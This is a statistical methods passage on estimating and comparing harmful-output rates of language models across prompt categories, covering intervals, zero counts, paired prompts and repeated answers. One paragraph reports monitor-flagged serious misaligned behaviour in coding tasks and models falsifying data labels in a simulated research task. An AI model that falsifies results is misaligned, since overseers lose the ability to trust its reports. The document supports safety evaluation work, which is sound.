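Larger collections give narrower intervals. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), seven models gave 1,535 harmful answers in 41,944 prompt-answer pairs, an average of 219 per model. If two models each gave 219 harmful answers to separate sets of prompts, the ratio of their rates would be accurate to within a factor of 1.2. Splitting those answers equally among 12 categories would leave 18 per model in each, and the factor would grow to about 1.9.

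Weights reduce the effective number of harmful answers. If every category has the same number of prompts, a model's harmful answers are worth about

(sum of w × x)² / (sum of w² × x)

equally weighted ones. In the running example, the candidate's 17 are worth 16 and the reference's 34 are worth 32, so little is lost. With a weight of 0.7 on privacy and 0.1 on each of the other categories, the reference's 34 would be worth only 16. Narrowing the example's own interval from a factor of 1.79 to 1.5 would take about 1,650 prompts per model instead of 800.

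Evaluators need rough estimates of the rates for such a calculation before the test starts. For clinical trials, Vanderbeek and colleagues estimate the rate in each stratum from earlier patients, assume a target ratio, and use both to calculate the variance of the log ratio. Evaluators could similarly estimate rates from results for a developer's previous model.

### Precision and power

The rule sets the width of the interval, as *Planning Study Size Based on Precision Rather Than Power* (2018) recommends for epidemiology. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight AI safety test suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranges from 15% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. Reaching 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts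 per model in a two-sided test.

If two models give harmful answers to 1% and 0.5% of prompts, testing each on 4,670 prompts would produce about 47 and 23 harmful answers. The 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.30 to 0.82. The test would probably detect the improvement but leave its size uncertain.

A developer may instead want to show that a new model is not much worse than the old one. *Introduction to Precisely* (Barrett, 2021), a guide to software for planning studies, calculates that two groups with equal rates of 1% need 4,374 observations each, or about 44 events each, for a 90% chance that the upper confidence limit for the ratio is at most 2. The 16 events in the table for a factor of 2 are not enough because the observed ratio will often be above 1 by chance.

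Ordinary sampling becomes impractical at very low rates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. It proposes steering the model toward harmful answers and using rare-event statistics to estimate the original probability from far fewer samples.

### Does the ratio differ between categories?

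An evaluator may want to know whether the candidate has improved more on one kind of harm than on another. Altman and Bland compare two ratios by subtracting their logarithms and adding the variances of those logarithms. For violence and self-harm in the running example, the difference is ln 0.50 − ln 0.75 = −0.405, and its standard error is √(0.140 + 0.573) = 0.845. Exponentiating gives a ratio of ratios of 0.67, with an interval from 0.13 to 3.5. The data are compatible with a much larger improvement on violence, a much larger improvement on self-harm, or no difference.

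A test of this size can detect only large contrasts between categories. In the two-category example used for the weights, the true ratios were 0.5 and 3, a sixfold difference. If 200 prompts per model and category gave exactly the expected counts of harmful outputs, 10 against 20 in A and 6 against 2 in B, the ratio of ratios would be 0.17, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.96. The P value, the probability of a contrast at least this large if the true ratios were equal, would be 0.045.

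The same method works on published results, because the standard error of a log ratio is ln(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.92. Altman and Bland apply this to trials of hormone replacement therapy, in which the risk ratio for fractures was 0.67 (0.46 to 0.98) in younger women and 0.88 (0.71 to 1.08) in older women. The ratio of the two is 0.76 with an interval from 0.49 to 1.17, so there is no good evidence that the effects differ, even though only the first result is statistically significant. The two estimates must be independent, so an evaluator can't use this method to compare one category with the overall result that includes it.

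Whether the effect varies across categories also depends on the measure. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* describes a trial of ultrasound for infants with suspected hip problems. The risk ratios were similar in the subgroups (P = 0.14), but the risk differences clearly were not (P < 0.001). In the running example, the ratio is 0.5 for both violence and fraud, but the difference is 5 percentage points for violence and 2 for fraud.

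### Chance findings among a dozen categories

Testing many categories makes false alarms likely. If two models are equally harmful in all 12 categories and each independent test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Comparing the ratios of every pair of categories would take 66 tests. Overlap between comparisons reduces the problem only a little. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated all six comparisons among four equally good models and found a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 26% from the formula for independent tests.

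Holm's correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. The evaluator sorts the P values and compares the smallest of 12 with 0.05/12 = 0.0042, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first P value that exceeds its threshold. The sixfold contrast with a P value of 0.045 would fail at the first step. The correction has to include every comparison the evaluator made. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all 36 pairs among nine models even though it highlights only eight of those pairs.

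When the groups are small, evaluators can also report the category ratios without testing them. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which measures how often computer-use agents leak information, has 117 cases in its main study but only 75, 24 and 18 for the three types of failure. It treats comparisons between the types as descriptive.

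## Categories with few or no harmful outputs

In recent safety tests, models often give no harmful answers in an entire category. A zero count can distort the confidence interval for the ratio, remove one of its limits, or make it uninformative. The effect depends on which model has the zero count and whether that model gave harmful answers in other categories.

### Category rates in 2026 system cards

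Developers publish their own safety results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the percentage of harmless answers, so the harmful-output rate is 100% minus that figure. Through the API, the interface for software developers, Opus 5 gave harmful answers to 3.66% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas. On child safety, Opus 5 and three of the four other Claude models in the comparison had a rate of 0%.

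OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also contain zeros, as does the later card in which Anthropic presents Claude Fable 5.1:

| Card and category | Published harmful or misaligned rates | Total given with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, child safety (API) | 0% for four models, 0.05% for one | none |
| Opus 5, election integrity (API) | 0% for four models, 0.67% for one | 300 prompts |
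| Fable 5.1, self-harm (consumer app) | 0% for two models, 0.09% and 0.18% for two | none |
| GPT-5.6, hate | 0% for three models, 1.8% to 3.5% for three | none |
| GPT-6 Astra, destructive action (with confirmation policy) | 0.0% for four models | none |
| GPT-6 Astra, most severe misalignment flags | none for two models | 54,218 tasks |

A reader cannot calculate an upper limit for a rate of 0% without knowing the total number of prompts. For the hate category, a reader can guess the total from the published scores. If every answer counts equally, 57 is the smallest number of prompts that could produce both of the other published scores, 0.982 and 0.965. With no harmful answers to 57 prompts, the upper limit of the Wilson interval would be 6.3%.

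Even the 300 election prompts leave some uncertainty about the ratio. Opus 5 refused 0.17% of the 300 harmless election prompts, which is less than one prompt, so more than 300 answers must have been scored. Fable 5's rate of 0.67% on the harmful prompts would be two harmful answers in 300. If Opus 5 had given no harmful answers in 300, and the prompts had been independent, the confidence interval for the ratio of its rate to Fable 5's would run from 0 to 2.8.

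Published margins of error are of little help when a category has few or no harmful outputs. Anthropic reports that 99.90% of Fable 5.1's answers on child safety were harmless, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points, a range that extends above 100%. Results of exactly 100% have no margin. Rounding adds uncertainty too, because OpenAI's table would also show one failure in more than 2,000 runs as 0.0%.

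OpenAI gives counts for a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automatic monitor flagged serious misaligned behavior by GPT-6 Astra in 34 of them, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts give a ratio of 0.47, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.70 if we treat the tasks as independent samples. The card also includes counts from an outside tester, Apollo Research. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100.

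### A zero in one category

The mildest case occurs in the running example, where the candidate gave no harmful answers on privacy but some in the other three categories. Its weighted rate of 2.9% therefore needs no correction. But Tang's proof for the additive-interval method assumes that the estimated variance in each category is close to the true variance, and the simple formula estimates the privacy variance as zero, so the multiplier of 1.274 allows for uncertainty in three categories instead of four.

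Tang also permits variances recovered from the category intervals. Dividing the width of each 95% Wilson interval by 2 × 1.96 gives standard errors of 1.59 percentage points for violence, 1.08 for fraud, 0.97 for self-harm and 0.48 for privacy. After weighting, they add up to 1.202, and the square root of their summed squares is 0.741. The multiplier becomes

1.96 × 0.741 / 1.202 = 1.208.

The candidate's interval narrows from 1.82–4.74% to 1.86–4.62%. Applying the same change to the reference narrows the Fieller interval for the ratio from 0.287–0.921 to 0.294–0.899. One empty category with a weight of 0.1 is therefore a minor problem.

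It becomes a major one when most categories are empty. Suppose a benchmark has 12 equally weighted categories with 200 prompts each, and a model gives five harmful answers in one category and none in the other 11. Its weighted rate is 0.21%. Only one category has a standard error above zero, so the multiplier stays at 1.96 and the additive-interval method adds up 12 full-width limits:

| Method | Upper limit for the weighted rate |
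|---|---|
| Additive-interval, simple standard errors | 2.20% |
| Additive-variance | 0.79% |
| Additive-interval, standard errors from widths | 0.44% |
| Clopper–Pearson for all 2,400 answers pooled | 0.49% |

Pooling is a fair benchmark here because the categories have equal weights and equal numbers of prompts. The simple standard errors make the upper limit more than four times too high. Calculating the standard errors from the interval widths instead brings the limit much closer to the pooled one, though slightly too low.

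### A category in which neither model has any

A double-zero category adds nothing to either weighted rate but adds uncertainty to both. If the reference model had also given no harmful answers on privacy, the ratio in the running example would be 2.9 / 5.6 = 0.518, with an additive-variance interval of 0.300 to 0.945. Dropping privacy would leave the ratio unchanged and narrow the interval only slightly, to 0.300 to 0.944.

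The choice matters more if the empty category has a large weight. With a weight of 0.7 on privacy and 0.1 on each of the others, the ratio is 0.53, and the same method gives:

| Treatment of privacy | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Kept, with 200 prompts per model | 0.25 to 1.51 |
| Kept, with 2,000 prompts per model and still no harmful answers | 0.31 to 0.98 |
| Dropped | 0.31 to 0.97 |

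Dropping the privacy category turns an inconclusive result into evidence that the candidate is safer, because the new ratio covers only violence, fraud and self-harm. Suppose the true privacy rates are 1% for the candidate and 0.1% for the reference, and the observed rates in the other categories are exactly right. The true ratio is then 0.93 with privacy and 0.53 without it. Even at these rates, about 11% of tests with 200 privacy prompts would produce no harmful answers from either model.

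For methods that assume the same ratio in every category, Laud (2017), in *Equal-tailed confidence intervals for comparison of rates*, says that an analyst may exclude a stratum (here, a prompt category) with no events because it contributes essentially no information about that ratio. He gives a crude demonstration that doubling the number of observations in such a stratum does not change the interval when events are rare. With fixed weights, the extra prompts do narrow the interval, as the table shows, because they limit how much the category could be adding to either model's harmful-output rate.

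Some researchers object to excluding these strata because they consider a study with no events in either group to be evidence that the two treatments do not differ. Laud accepts this argument for the difference between two rates but not for their ratio, because both rates can be low while one is many times the other. He leaves open a possible exception for a stratum whose relative group sizes differ greatly from those in other strata.

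An evaluator who drops a double-zero category is therefore relying on a constant ratio across categories, the same strong assumption that estimated weights require.

### The candidate has none at all

Suppose the candidate gives no harmful answers to its 800 prompts, while the reference keeps its original counts. The ratio and its lower limit are zero, and the log-ratio interval does not exist. With simple standard errors, the multiplier for the additive-interval method is 0/0, so it must be calculated from the interval widths instead. All four widths are equal, so the multiplier is 1.96 × √0.30 = 1.074, where 0.30 is the sum of the squared weights.

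The two MOVER methods, which nearly agreed in the original example, now give very different upper limits. Each Fieller limit below is the candidate's upper limit divided by about 5.5 percentage points, a figure that depends only on the reference:

| Method | Upper limit for the candidate's rate | Upper limit for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Additive-variance, Wilson limits | 1.03% | 0.188 |
| Additive-interval, Wilson limits | 0.57% | 0.105 |
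| Additive-interval, Clopper–Pearson limits for the candidate | 0.97% | 0.178 |
| Exact worst-case bound | 0.73% | 0.134 |

From the same data, a developer could report that the reference model gives harmful answers either at least five times or at least nine times as often as the candidate.

The exact upper bound on the weighted harmful-output rate is the highest rate at which a test would still have a 2.5% chance of producing no harmful outputs. That chance depends on the expected number of harmful outputs across all categories, which can be at most about 3.69 because e^(−3.69) is about 0.025. The weighted rate is highest when all the expected harmful outputs are in the category with the most weight per prompt. In the example, that category is violence, which has a weight of 0.4 and a rate of up to 1.83%, so the bound is 0.4 × 1.83% = 0.73%.

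The additive-interval limit is too low. If the candidate's true harmful-output rate were 1.5% on violence prompts and zero elsewhere, its weighted rate would be 0.60%, above the limit of 0.57%. The candidate would still pass all 800 prompts in 4.9% of tests, almost twice the intended 2.5%.

The fault comes from narrowing the Wilson intervals. MOVER assumes that the distance from an estimate to its limit is proportional to the multiplier z, but for a count of zero the Wilson distance is z² / (n + z²), which is almost proportional to z². With 200 prompts, reducing z from 1.96 to 1.074 therefore cuts the distance by 70%, from 1.88% to 0.57%, instead of by 45%. The Wilson limit for a zero count is close to the Clopper–Pearson limit at the usual 95% level, but far below it at the narrowed level. A model with a true rate of 0.57% would give no harmful answers to 200 prompts 32% of the time, while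 the narrowed limit is supposed to allow only 14%. Clopper–Pearson limits avoid the problem but make the result higher than necessary.

The additive-variance method errs in the other direction. It squares the distances and adds them, as if each were a multiple of a standard error, although the candidate's possible harmful answers are too few for a normal distribution. With the same number of prompts in every category, the three main results are approximately 1.88% times a single factor:

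- additive-interval: the sum of the squared weights, 0.30
- exact bound: the largest weight, 0.40
- additive-variance: the square root of the sum of the squared weights, 0.55.

For any set of weights, the second factor is at least as large as the first and no larger than the third. If the weights are equal, the first two factors are the same, and the additive-interval method is nearly exact.

The additive-variance method looks worse with equal weights. If a system had no violations in AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, the exact upper bound for its violation rate would be 0.031%. The additive-interval limit would be 0.032% and the additive-variance limit 0.110%. Only the additive-variance limit is above AILuminate's 0.1% cut-off for the grade Excellent, so an evaluator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that having no violations in 12,000 prompts was not enough to establish the grade.

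### The reference has none, or neither model does

If the reference gives no harmful answers and the candidate keeps its original counts, the ratio is undefined and its interval has no upper limit. The assumption that fails is that the data show the denominator to be above zero. A lower limit still exists, because the reference's rate can't be higher than its own upper limit. With b equal to zero, the Fieller formula reduces to

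√[T₁² − (T₁ − L₁)²] / U₀.

With additive-variance limits, the lower limit on the ratio is 2.72% / 1.03% = 2.64, so the candidate gives harmful answers at least 2.6 times as often as the reference. The additive-interval method gives 4.7, which is too high for the same reason that its upper limit is too low for a model with no harmful outputs in any category. Using the exact bound of 0.73% for the reference gives about 3.7. For a cautious claim, an evaluator should use the additive-variance result, or the exact bound if the difference between the two results matters.

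If neither model gives any harmful answers, the interval for the ratio runs from zero to infinity. Tang's formulas and Laud's supplement both give this result. No assumption about the shape of the distribution can narrow it, because the data are compatible with any ratio between two very small rates.

When neither model produces a harmful output, even a large test does little to narrow the ratio of their rates. In OpenAI's simulation, neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol received a flag at the highest severity level in 54,218 tasks. If the tasks were independent draws, the upper confidence bound on each model's true flag rate would be about 68 per million. The ratio of the two rates could still be 1/1,000 or 1,000. The informative results are the upper bound for each model and the interval for the difference between their rates. In the running example, if neither model gave a harmful answer in 800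 prompts each, the additive-variance interval for the difference would be −1.03 to +1.03 percentage points.

### Adding one half

The oldest remedy is to add 0.5 to the harmful and harmless counts. According to Laud, the original purpose was to reduce bias from infinite observed values. In meta-analysis, researchers often add 0.5 only in strata with a zero count, because these would otherwise get no weight.

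Laud objects to calling this adjustment a "continuity correction", its usual name, and suggests "sparse data adjustment" instead. A true continuity correction raises coverage above the stated level, but this adjustment removes uninformative intervals from zero to infinity without generally improving coverage. He also warns that the adjustment can worsen coverage when the strata have inverse-variance weights.

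Suppose again that the candidate has no harmful answers and the reference has its original counts. Adding 0.5 to every harmful and harmless count raises the ratio from 0 to 0.042, and the delta method then gives an interval from 0.009 to 0.198. The upper limit is reasonable, but the lower limit is an artifact because it excludes a ratio of 0, which is the ratio the evaluators observed.

If neither model has any harmful answers, the adjusted ratio is 1, with an interval from 0.12 to 8.5. Both the ratio and the interval come entirely from the added halves, so they are not evidence that the models are similar. If the true rates were 0.1% and 0.001% in every category, the true ratio would be 100. Neither model would have any harmful answers in about 45% of tests, and in all of those tests the interval would miss the true ratio.

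The bias is obvious when the two models answer different numbers of prompts. If one answers 100 and the other 1,000, and neither gives a harmful answer, the adjusted rates are 0.5/101 and 0.5/1,001, a ratio of 9.9. A model could therefore appear about ten times as harmful as another only because API failures removed most of its answers.

Adding half a harmful answer to each category also inflates the total when there are many categories. If a model gave no harmful answers to AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, the adjustment would add six across the 12 categories, for a rate of 0.05%. That is above the exact upper bound of 0.031%. A model with a true rate of 0.05% would give no harmful answers in only about one in 400 such tests.

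### Priors and exact limits

Bayesian methods replace the added halves with a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before the test. With the Jeffreys prior, however, the posterior mean after 200 prompts with no harmful answers is 0.5/201, or 0.25%, the same as the adjusted rate. Independent Jeffreys priors for 12 categories therefore give the same estimate of 0.05% after 12,000 harmless answers. Together, these individually weak priors amount to a firm expectation that some category produces harm.

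A prior based on earlier versions of the model could be more realistic, but the interval then depends on the assumption that the new version resembles the old ones, which is often what the test is meant to check. If the reference model gives no harmful answers, the ratio's upper limit will depend almost entirely on the prior, so evaluators should show how much that limit changes under a different prior.

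Combining exact limits from separate categories does not produce an exact interval, even for a simple difference. In the all-zero example, using Clopper–Pearson limits in the additive-variance formula lowers the candidate's upper limit only from 1.03% to 1.00%. Laud still found MOVER with Clopper–Pearson limits "quite successful" for two groups without strata.

He applies it to the trial with 5 events among 56 people in one group and none among 29 in the other. The ratio has a lower limit of 0.55 (0.63 with Wilson limits) and no upper limit. A compromise halfway between Jeffreys and Clopper–Pearson limits gives an interval from 0.67 to about 10 million. The upper limit is finite only because the compromise sets a rate's lower limit very slightly above zero when there are no events. Score intervals, which CRAN's *Stratified 2x2 Tables* recommends for tables with empty cells, cannot supply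 the missing information either.

An exact upper bound for a weighted rate has to consider all the categories together. For every combination of true category rates, a computer calculates the probability of getting a weighted rate at or below the observed one. The bound is the highest true weighted rate among the combinations for which this probability is at least 2.5%. With no harmful answers, the search reduces to the short calculation above. With harmful answers in several categories, the search takes much more computing and improves little on MOVER unless the counts are tiny.

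### Merging categories

Merging an empty category with a similar one removes the zero, but it can also change the weights. In the running example, merging self-harm and privacy gives the candidate 3 harmful answers in 400 and the reference 6 in 400, with a combined weight of 0.3. The weighted rates become 2.825% and 5.65%, and the ratio falls from 0.509 to exactly 0.5. Under AILuminate's rule, this drop would raise the candidate's grade from Good to Very Good.

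Self-harm had a weight of 0.2 and privacy had a weight of 0.1, but merging them gives each a weight of 0.15 because they have equal numbers of prompts. This increases the weight of privacy, where the candidate did best. The weights would have stayed the same if self-harm had had twice as many prompts as privacy.

An evaluator who merges categories after seeing which ones had no harmful outputs is using the results to choose the weights. It is safer to set the categories in advance and make each one large enough that the reference model should give a few harmful answers in it. This still loses information, because the results for a merged "personal harms" category cannot show that one model fails only on self-harm.

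### Where extra prompts help

More data are the only remedy that adds information, but the category with the fewest harmful answers is not always the best place for them. If a model has no harmful answers anywhere, the exact upper bound is approximately

3.69 × the largest value of (weight / number of prompts).

In the running example, this value is highest for violence. Another 200 violence prompts with no harmful answers would lower the candidate's bound from 0.73% to 0.55%, at which point fraud would determine the bound, while 200 more such privacy prompts would leave it at 0.73%. If the original 800 prompts had been divided in proportion to the weights, as 320, 240, 160 and 80, the bound would have been 0.46%.

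Extra prompts improve the ratio estimate most when they go to a model with no observed harmful answers, especially if it is the reference. But evaluators must not stop as soon as a harmful answer appears. If the reference's true rate is 0.1%, stopping then gives an observed rate that averages 0.69%, almost seven times too high, so the ratio tends to be far too low. Evaluators can avoid this bias by fixing the number of extra prompts beforehand and sending all of them, whatever the results.

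Harder prompts produce harmful answers more often. OpenAI introduced its current test conversations because models had come close to perfect scores on the earlier ones. It built the new set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Such a test may measure the ratio precisely, but only for difficult conversations. The result is especially unlikely to match the ratio in ordinary use if evaluators choose prompts that one of the two models is known to have failed.

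## When both models answer the same prompts, or answer them repeatedly

The intervals so far assume that every answer comes from a separate prompt, drawn independently for each model. In most evaluations, both models answer the same prompts, which usually narrows the interval for the ratio. Many evaluations also include several answers to each prompt or several prompts written from one template. Treating those answers as independent makes the interval too narrow.

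### Counting prompts in pairs

When two models share prompts, each prompt yields a pair of labels, and the evaluator has to keep the pairs as well as the totals. Suppose the models in the running example had answered the same 200 violence prompts, with 10 and 20 harmful answers as before:

| | Reference harmful | Reference harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Candidate harmless | 15 | 175 | 190 |
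| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Five of the 200 prompts drew harmful outputs from both models. If the models' failures were unrelated, we would expect only one such prompt (200 × 5% × 10%). There are probably more because some prompts are harder for any model to handle safely. A batch with many hard prompts raises both observed rates, and an easy batch lowers both, so part of the sampling error cancels when we compare the rates.

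The correlation between the two models' labels measures this overlap. With x₁₁ for the number of prompts on which both failed, it is

(n × x₁₁ − x₁ × x₀) / √[x₁(n − x₁) × x₀(n − x₀)],

or 800 / 2,615 = 0.31 for violence. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular tests of ability. Rare harms often can't reach the top of that range. DelRocco, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *New Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk of Two Correlated Proportions*, give the bounds, which follow from the fact that x₁₁ cannot exceed the smaller total. The maximum for violence is 0.69. For rare harms it is roughly the square root of the ratio, so if the candidate is a tenth as harmful as the reference, the correlation can't be much above 0.3.

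Miller recommends a paired analysis whenever two models share questions, and calls the gain in precision "free". His formula for the standard error of a difference subtracts, under the square root, 2 × the correlation × the product of the two standard errors. For the violence category, this lowers the standard error from 2.62 to 2.21 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference becomes −9.3 to −0.7 points and, unlike the interval for separate prompts, excludes zero.

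### Adding the correlation to MOVER and Fieller

MOVER needs the same extra term, with distances to the limits in place of standard errors. Writing ρ for the correlation, the limits for a difference d are

- lower limit: d − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₀ − p₀)² − 2ρ(p₁ − l₁)(u₀ − p₀)]
- upper limit: d + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₀ − l₀)² − 2ρ(u₁ − p₁)(p₀ − l₀)].

For a ratio, the method tests T₁ − rT₀, so the new term also contains r. Because r appears there only to the first power, the term changes only the middle coefficient of the Fieller quadratic. The values of a and c stay as they were, and b becomes

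- lower end: T₁T₀ − ρ(T₁ − L₁)(U₀ − T₀)
- upper end: T₁T₀ − ρ(U₁ − T₁)(T₀ − L₀).

Here ρ has to be the correlation between the two weighted rates, which the evaluator can build up from the categories. A category's covariance is (x₁₁/n − p₁p₀)/n. Multiplying each covariance by the squared weight and adding up the results gives the covariance of the weighted rates. The table continues the example with invented numbers of shared failures, and its covariances are in squared percentage points:

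| Category | Prompts on which both failed | Covariance | Covariance × weight² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 5 | 1.000 | 0.160 |
| Fraud | 2 | 0.460 | 0.041 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 0.235 | 0.009 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The sum is 0.211. Dividing it by the product of the two weighted rates' standard errors gives 0.211 / (0.706 × 0.968) = 0.31. We could not have averaged the category correlations instead, because the privacy correlation is undefined (0/0) when the candidate has no harmful answers in that category.

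With ρ = 0.3, b is 16.53 − 0.3 × 1.083 × 2.263 = 15.79 at the lower end and 16.53 − 0.3 × 1.841 × 1.589 = 15.65 at the upper end. The interval for the ratio narrows from 0.287–0.921 to 0.315–0.847.

### A correlation based on eight prompts

Both models produced harmful output on only eight of the 800 prompts, and the correlation depends heavily on these shared failures. For self-harm, the correlation is 0.28 with one shared failure, but it would have been −0.02 with none and 0.57 with two. For violence, the MOVER interval for the ratio has an upper limit of 0.92 with five shared failures. With two, the limit would be just over 1, and the violence results alone would no longer show that the candidate is safer.

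Newcombe's correction makes the estimate more conservative. When the correlation is positive, it in effect subtracts half a prompt from the number of shared failures, but it never takes the correlation below zero. Applied to each category, it lowers the weighted correlation from 0.31 to 0.26 and widens the interval to 0.311–0.858. In *Comments on “New Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk of Two Correlated Proportions”*, Laud (2025) sees no reason to omit the correction for ratios when researchers already use it for differences.

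If both models produce harmful outputs on very few of the same prompts, an evaluator can set the correlation to zero. This gives the same interval as if the models had answered separate prompts, which is too wide as long as the true correlation is positive.

### Paired intervals from biostatistics

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test each patient twice. The simplest paired interval is the log-ratio interval with the variance

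1/x₁ + 1/x₀ − 2x₁₁/(x₁x₀).

On violence this is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.10, compared with 0.14 for separate prompts. The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, so adding prompts that neither model fails on leaves the interval unchanged.

Bonett and Price (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Binomial Proportions Based on Paired Data*, drop the prompts on which neither model failed. *The Bonett-Price hybrid Wilson score confidence interval* sets out the steps in R code. In the violence category, 25 prompts remain, of which the candidate failed 10 and the reference failed 20. The method calculates a Wilson interval for each model's share of the 25, then divides the lower limit of one by the upper limit of the other, and vice versa. This would normally give too wide a range, so the method uses a smaller multiplier in the Wilson intervals, in this case 1.81 instead of 1.96.

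The score interval applies Wilson's approach to the ratio, testing each proposed ratio with the standard error that would apply if it were true.

The next table compares the methods on the violence prompts and on a study of 21 children that both DelRocco's team and Laud use as an example. Two of the children had overreactive airways before a stem cell transplant and eight had them afterward; one child had them both times.

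| Method | Violence, ratio 0.50 | Airway study, ratio 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired log-ratio | 0.27 to 0.93 | 0.06 to 1.00 |
| MOVER, Wilson limits | 0.27 to 0.92 | 0.07 to 0.87 |
| MOVER with Newcombe's correction | 0.27 to 0.94 | 0.07 to 0.90 |
| Bonett–Price | 0.27 to 0.93 | 0.07 to 0.92 |
| Score | 0.26 to 0.92 | 0.07 to 0.91 |

DelRocco and colleagues simulated 2,235 combinations of sample size, rates and correlation. In most of them, MOVER without Newcombe's correction had lower coverage than the other methods, so its narrow interval in the airway study is not a sign of quality. The shortfall was often small. With a denominator rate of 20%, a ratio of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2, MOVER's coverage was 94.6% for 30 pairs and 94.9% for 60. The log-ratio interval had 95.9% coverage for 30 pairs in that setting, but only 93.3% when the correlation was 0.6. Bonett and Price had found that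 their intervals performed as well as or better than an earlier score method, but in the newer simulations the score interval performed better with small samples and strong correlations.

None of these simulations used a rate below 10% in the denominator, so they are weak evidence about harmful outputs. One of the study's real data sets has lower rates. Among 1,430 women, a scan flagged 45 and biopsies found cancer in 23. The score and MOVER intervals for the ratio were nearly identical, at 1.28 to 3.03 and 1.27 to 2.99.

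DelRocco and colleagues also proposed a more cautious score interval, but Laud found that it gives inconsistent results when the two rates are swapped. For the airway study, the interval is 0.056 to 0.946. Swapping the rates should give the reciprocals, 1.06 to 18.0, but it gives 1.09 to 15.4. Laud published a corrected version. In ratesci's *Paired contrasts*, he now recommends a score interval with a further correction for skewness, which gives 0.04 to 0.93 for the airway study. According to the guide, this interval's average coverage is close to 95%, with misses split evenly between the two sides, and MOVER is inferior even with Newcombe's correction and Jeffreys limits.

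For a single category, an evaluator should therefore prefer the score interval. But these score formulas take only one table of pairs, so MOVER is simpler for rates that combine several categories with fixed weights.

### Ten answers to one prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators often collect several answers to each prompt. The answers to one prompt form a cluster, a group of observations that are more alike than observations from different groups. The within-prompt correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if all answers to a prompt get the same label.

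The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of a rate, compared with the same number of independent answers. For K answers per prompt it is

1 + (K − 1) × within-prompt correlation.

If a model answers each of 200 prompts ten times and the within-prompt correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 2,000 answers then give as much information as about 2,000 / 5.5 = 364 independent ones. More answers to the same prompts cannot raise the equivalent number above 200 / 0.5 = 400.

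Miller, who introduced many AI evaluators to this problem, gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Answers to the same question then have a correlation of 1/3. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. He advises evaluators to average each question's answers first and calculate the standard error from those averages.

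Evaluators should not lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier results, because doing so can change the harmful-output rate. A model that gives a harmful answer to each prompt 5% of the time may give none at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next word.

### Prompts from one template

Related prompts cause the same problem as repeated answers. Miller measured how much standard errors grew when he took account of related questions in three tests of ability. The last two columns follow from his figures:

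| Test | Questions | Clusters | Increase in standard error | Design effect | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | 9.3 | 1,030 |
| MGSM (each question in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | 3.5 | 710 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | 1.2 | 2,890 |

Safety benchmarks can have far larger clusters. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, expand 200 harmful requests into a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. They turn each request into a template, paraphrase the template twice and fill in the blanks of each version five ways, which gives up to 15 harmful variants per request and language.

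MGSM's design effect implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of one question. If the variants of a harmful request were equally similar, they would be equivalent to at most 200 / 0.28, or about 700, independent prompts. The true figure could be higher, since translation sometimes changes a model's behavior substantially. Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, gave no harmful answers to the original English requests but failed on 13.7% of the translated ones. The variants are useful for finding such failures, but they can't replace a wider range of requests.

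### Prompt noise and answer noise

Whether more prompts or more answers per prompt would help depends on where the variation comes from. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prompt noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from answer noise, which comes from the randomness of a model's answers to a given question. Its data cover mathematics and coding, so the balance between the two may be different for harmful outputs.

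The chance of a correct answer varied between questions roughly as a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's overall accuracy. The model therefore gets most questions either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. This distribution implies a within-prompt correlation of exactly 0.5, the value in the example above.

When two models answer the same questions, much of the prompt noise cancels in the difference between them, but the answer noise does not, because the random variation in one model's answers is independent of the other's. In a test with 1,000 answers per question on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, answer noise in the difference was about twice as large as prompt noise, measured by standard deviation. Answer noise therefore made up about 80% of the variance, so ten answers per question instead of one would have cut the total variance by 72%. For two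 versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, answer noise was about six times as large as prompt noise.

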